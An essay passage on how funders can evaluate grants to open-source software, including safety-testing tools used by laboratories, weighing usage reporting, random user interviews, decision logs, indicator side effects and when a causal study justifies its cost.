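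Opt-in usage reporting is harder to justify. If the user switches it on, the software sends its developers a count of runs. According to the Sovereign Tech Fund's report, basic open-source software shouldn't track its users. With safety tools, even the name of the tested model could reveal an unreleased product, so the software should send only its own version and the number of runs. But automated systems can inflate that number as easily as they inflate downloads. Maintainers would also have to run and secure a server to receive the data.

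The resulting total would be very uncertain too. Suppose 3 of 30 known adopters have switched reporting on. The true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%, so the evaluator would have to multiply the reported runs by between 4 and 47. For a tool that laboratories use on unreleased models, the funder should probably leave the reporting feature out.

Annual interviews with about ten users cost more per answer but reveal much more. Users can describe what they would have done without the tool while they still remember, and a laboratory can confirm that a result mattered without giving details of its model. The interviews take no time from maintainers if the funder hires someone else to conduct them. The interviewer should choose users at random from the register, because a developer who needs the grant renewed will suggest satisfied users.

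The most valuable record, and the hardest to get, is a log of decisions that the tool influenced. Before running a test, the laboratory writes down what it plans to do. Afterwards it adds the test result, the tool's version and what the laboratory did. Without the first entry, people can easily credit a test with a decision they had already made.

Laboratories have good reasons to refuse to share the log, since it would describe weaknesses in their products and might be used against them in court. They could keep the log themselves and let an auditor confirm the number of changed decisions, or release entries after two years. If funding depends on that number, someone will log trivial changes. The log should therefore also include warnings that the laboratory ignored and precautions that it dropped after a test found no problems.

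Osborne and colleagues warn that indicators can steer a project in unintended directions. Maintainers who know that renewal depends on how quickly they make corrections may rush them. The funder can discourage this by also checking how many corrections failed, and by treating a missed target as a reason to talk to the team before deciding on renewal.

### How interviews and numbers check each other

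The Sovereign Tech Fund's pilot report concludes that uniform metrics can't measure the success of different kinds of infrastructure. Its example is curl, which is in billions of phones, so one download by a manufacturer can represent an enormous number of users. This is a strong argument against judging every project by downloads, but it doesn't rule out choosing separate metrics for each project.

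For the report, interviewers from outside the programme team spoke to six of the nine pilot projects, and two of the interviews show which numbers an evaluator should collect. One project had used the money to set up an emergency team on call around the clock, so an evaluator could compare the length of outages before and after to test whether this helped. Another had paid junior developers to start maintaining the software while senior ones carried on as volunteers. If those juniors were already contributing, the number of contributors wouldn't have changed, so the evaluator should look at who reviews and merges the code.

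Evaluators can also use the numbers to decide what to ask maintainers. For example, Domenech Burin found a rise in new issues, and a few conversations could establish whether it came from more engaged users or a growing backlog.

The pilot interviews had weaknesses that quantitative data could have offset. Participation was voluntary, and six of the nine projects took part, so even if all six were satisfied, the share among all nine could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. The interviewers spoke to funding recipients but not to users of the software. The report came out in April 2023, a month before the contracts were due to end, so it couldn't cover lasting effects.

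Osborne and colleagues suggest collecting evidence in different orders for different programmes. With nine projects, an evaluator can begin with interviews and ask recipients which data would show their work and what else might explain a change. With 1,200, it makes more sense to start with repository data, group the projects by maturity, and then study about ten in depth. Some of the ten should be chosen at random and others because their numbers look odd. A third option is to collect both kinds of evidence at once and rate each project's maturity, but this takes a long time and people disagree about what maturity means.

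When the two kinds of evidence conflict, averaging them would hide the conflict. For example, the number of adopters might triple while the ten users interviewed run no more tests than before. The new adopters may have tried the tool once and left, or the interviewer may have spoken only to earlier adopters. The dates in the register would show which explanation is right.

### When a causal study costs too much

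A causal study of one small grant is rarely worth the money. Suppose the grant was £30,000 and a careful comparison with unfunded projects would cost £40,000. Even if the study showed that the grant had achieved nothing, the funder would save at most £30,000 by not making another such grant. The study would probably be inconclusive anyway, because one funded project is far too few to reliably detect even a doubling of use.

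A £100,000 study can be worth its cost for a programme that makes 100 such grants a year. If the study has a 25% chance of leading the funder to stop wasting £600,000 a year, the expected saving is £150,000 in the first year.

Small programmes can often interview everyone they fund. According to hugovk's *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, the Sovereign Tech Agency's 2025 fellowship paid six maintainers, and its evaluation covered all of them. One of the six, hugovk, credits the fellowship with providing time to release two versions of Python smoothly and to train others. A count of commits would mostly miss these benefits. Having just rejoined the programme, hugovk has a reason to speak well of it, but other Python developers could confirm most of the account.

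For a single small grant, the funder needs only the cost record, a baseline, one result that would count as failure, and an interview after a year. The funder should use the same form for every grant so that an evaluator can later combine the records. Many of NGI's grants were too small to study individually, but with consistent records, a few hundred could have supported a causal study.
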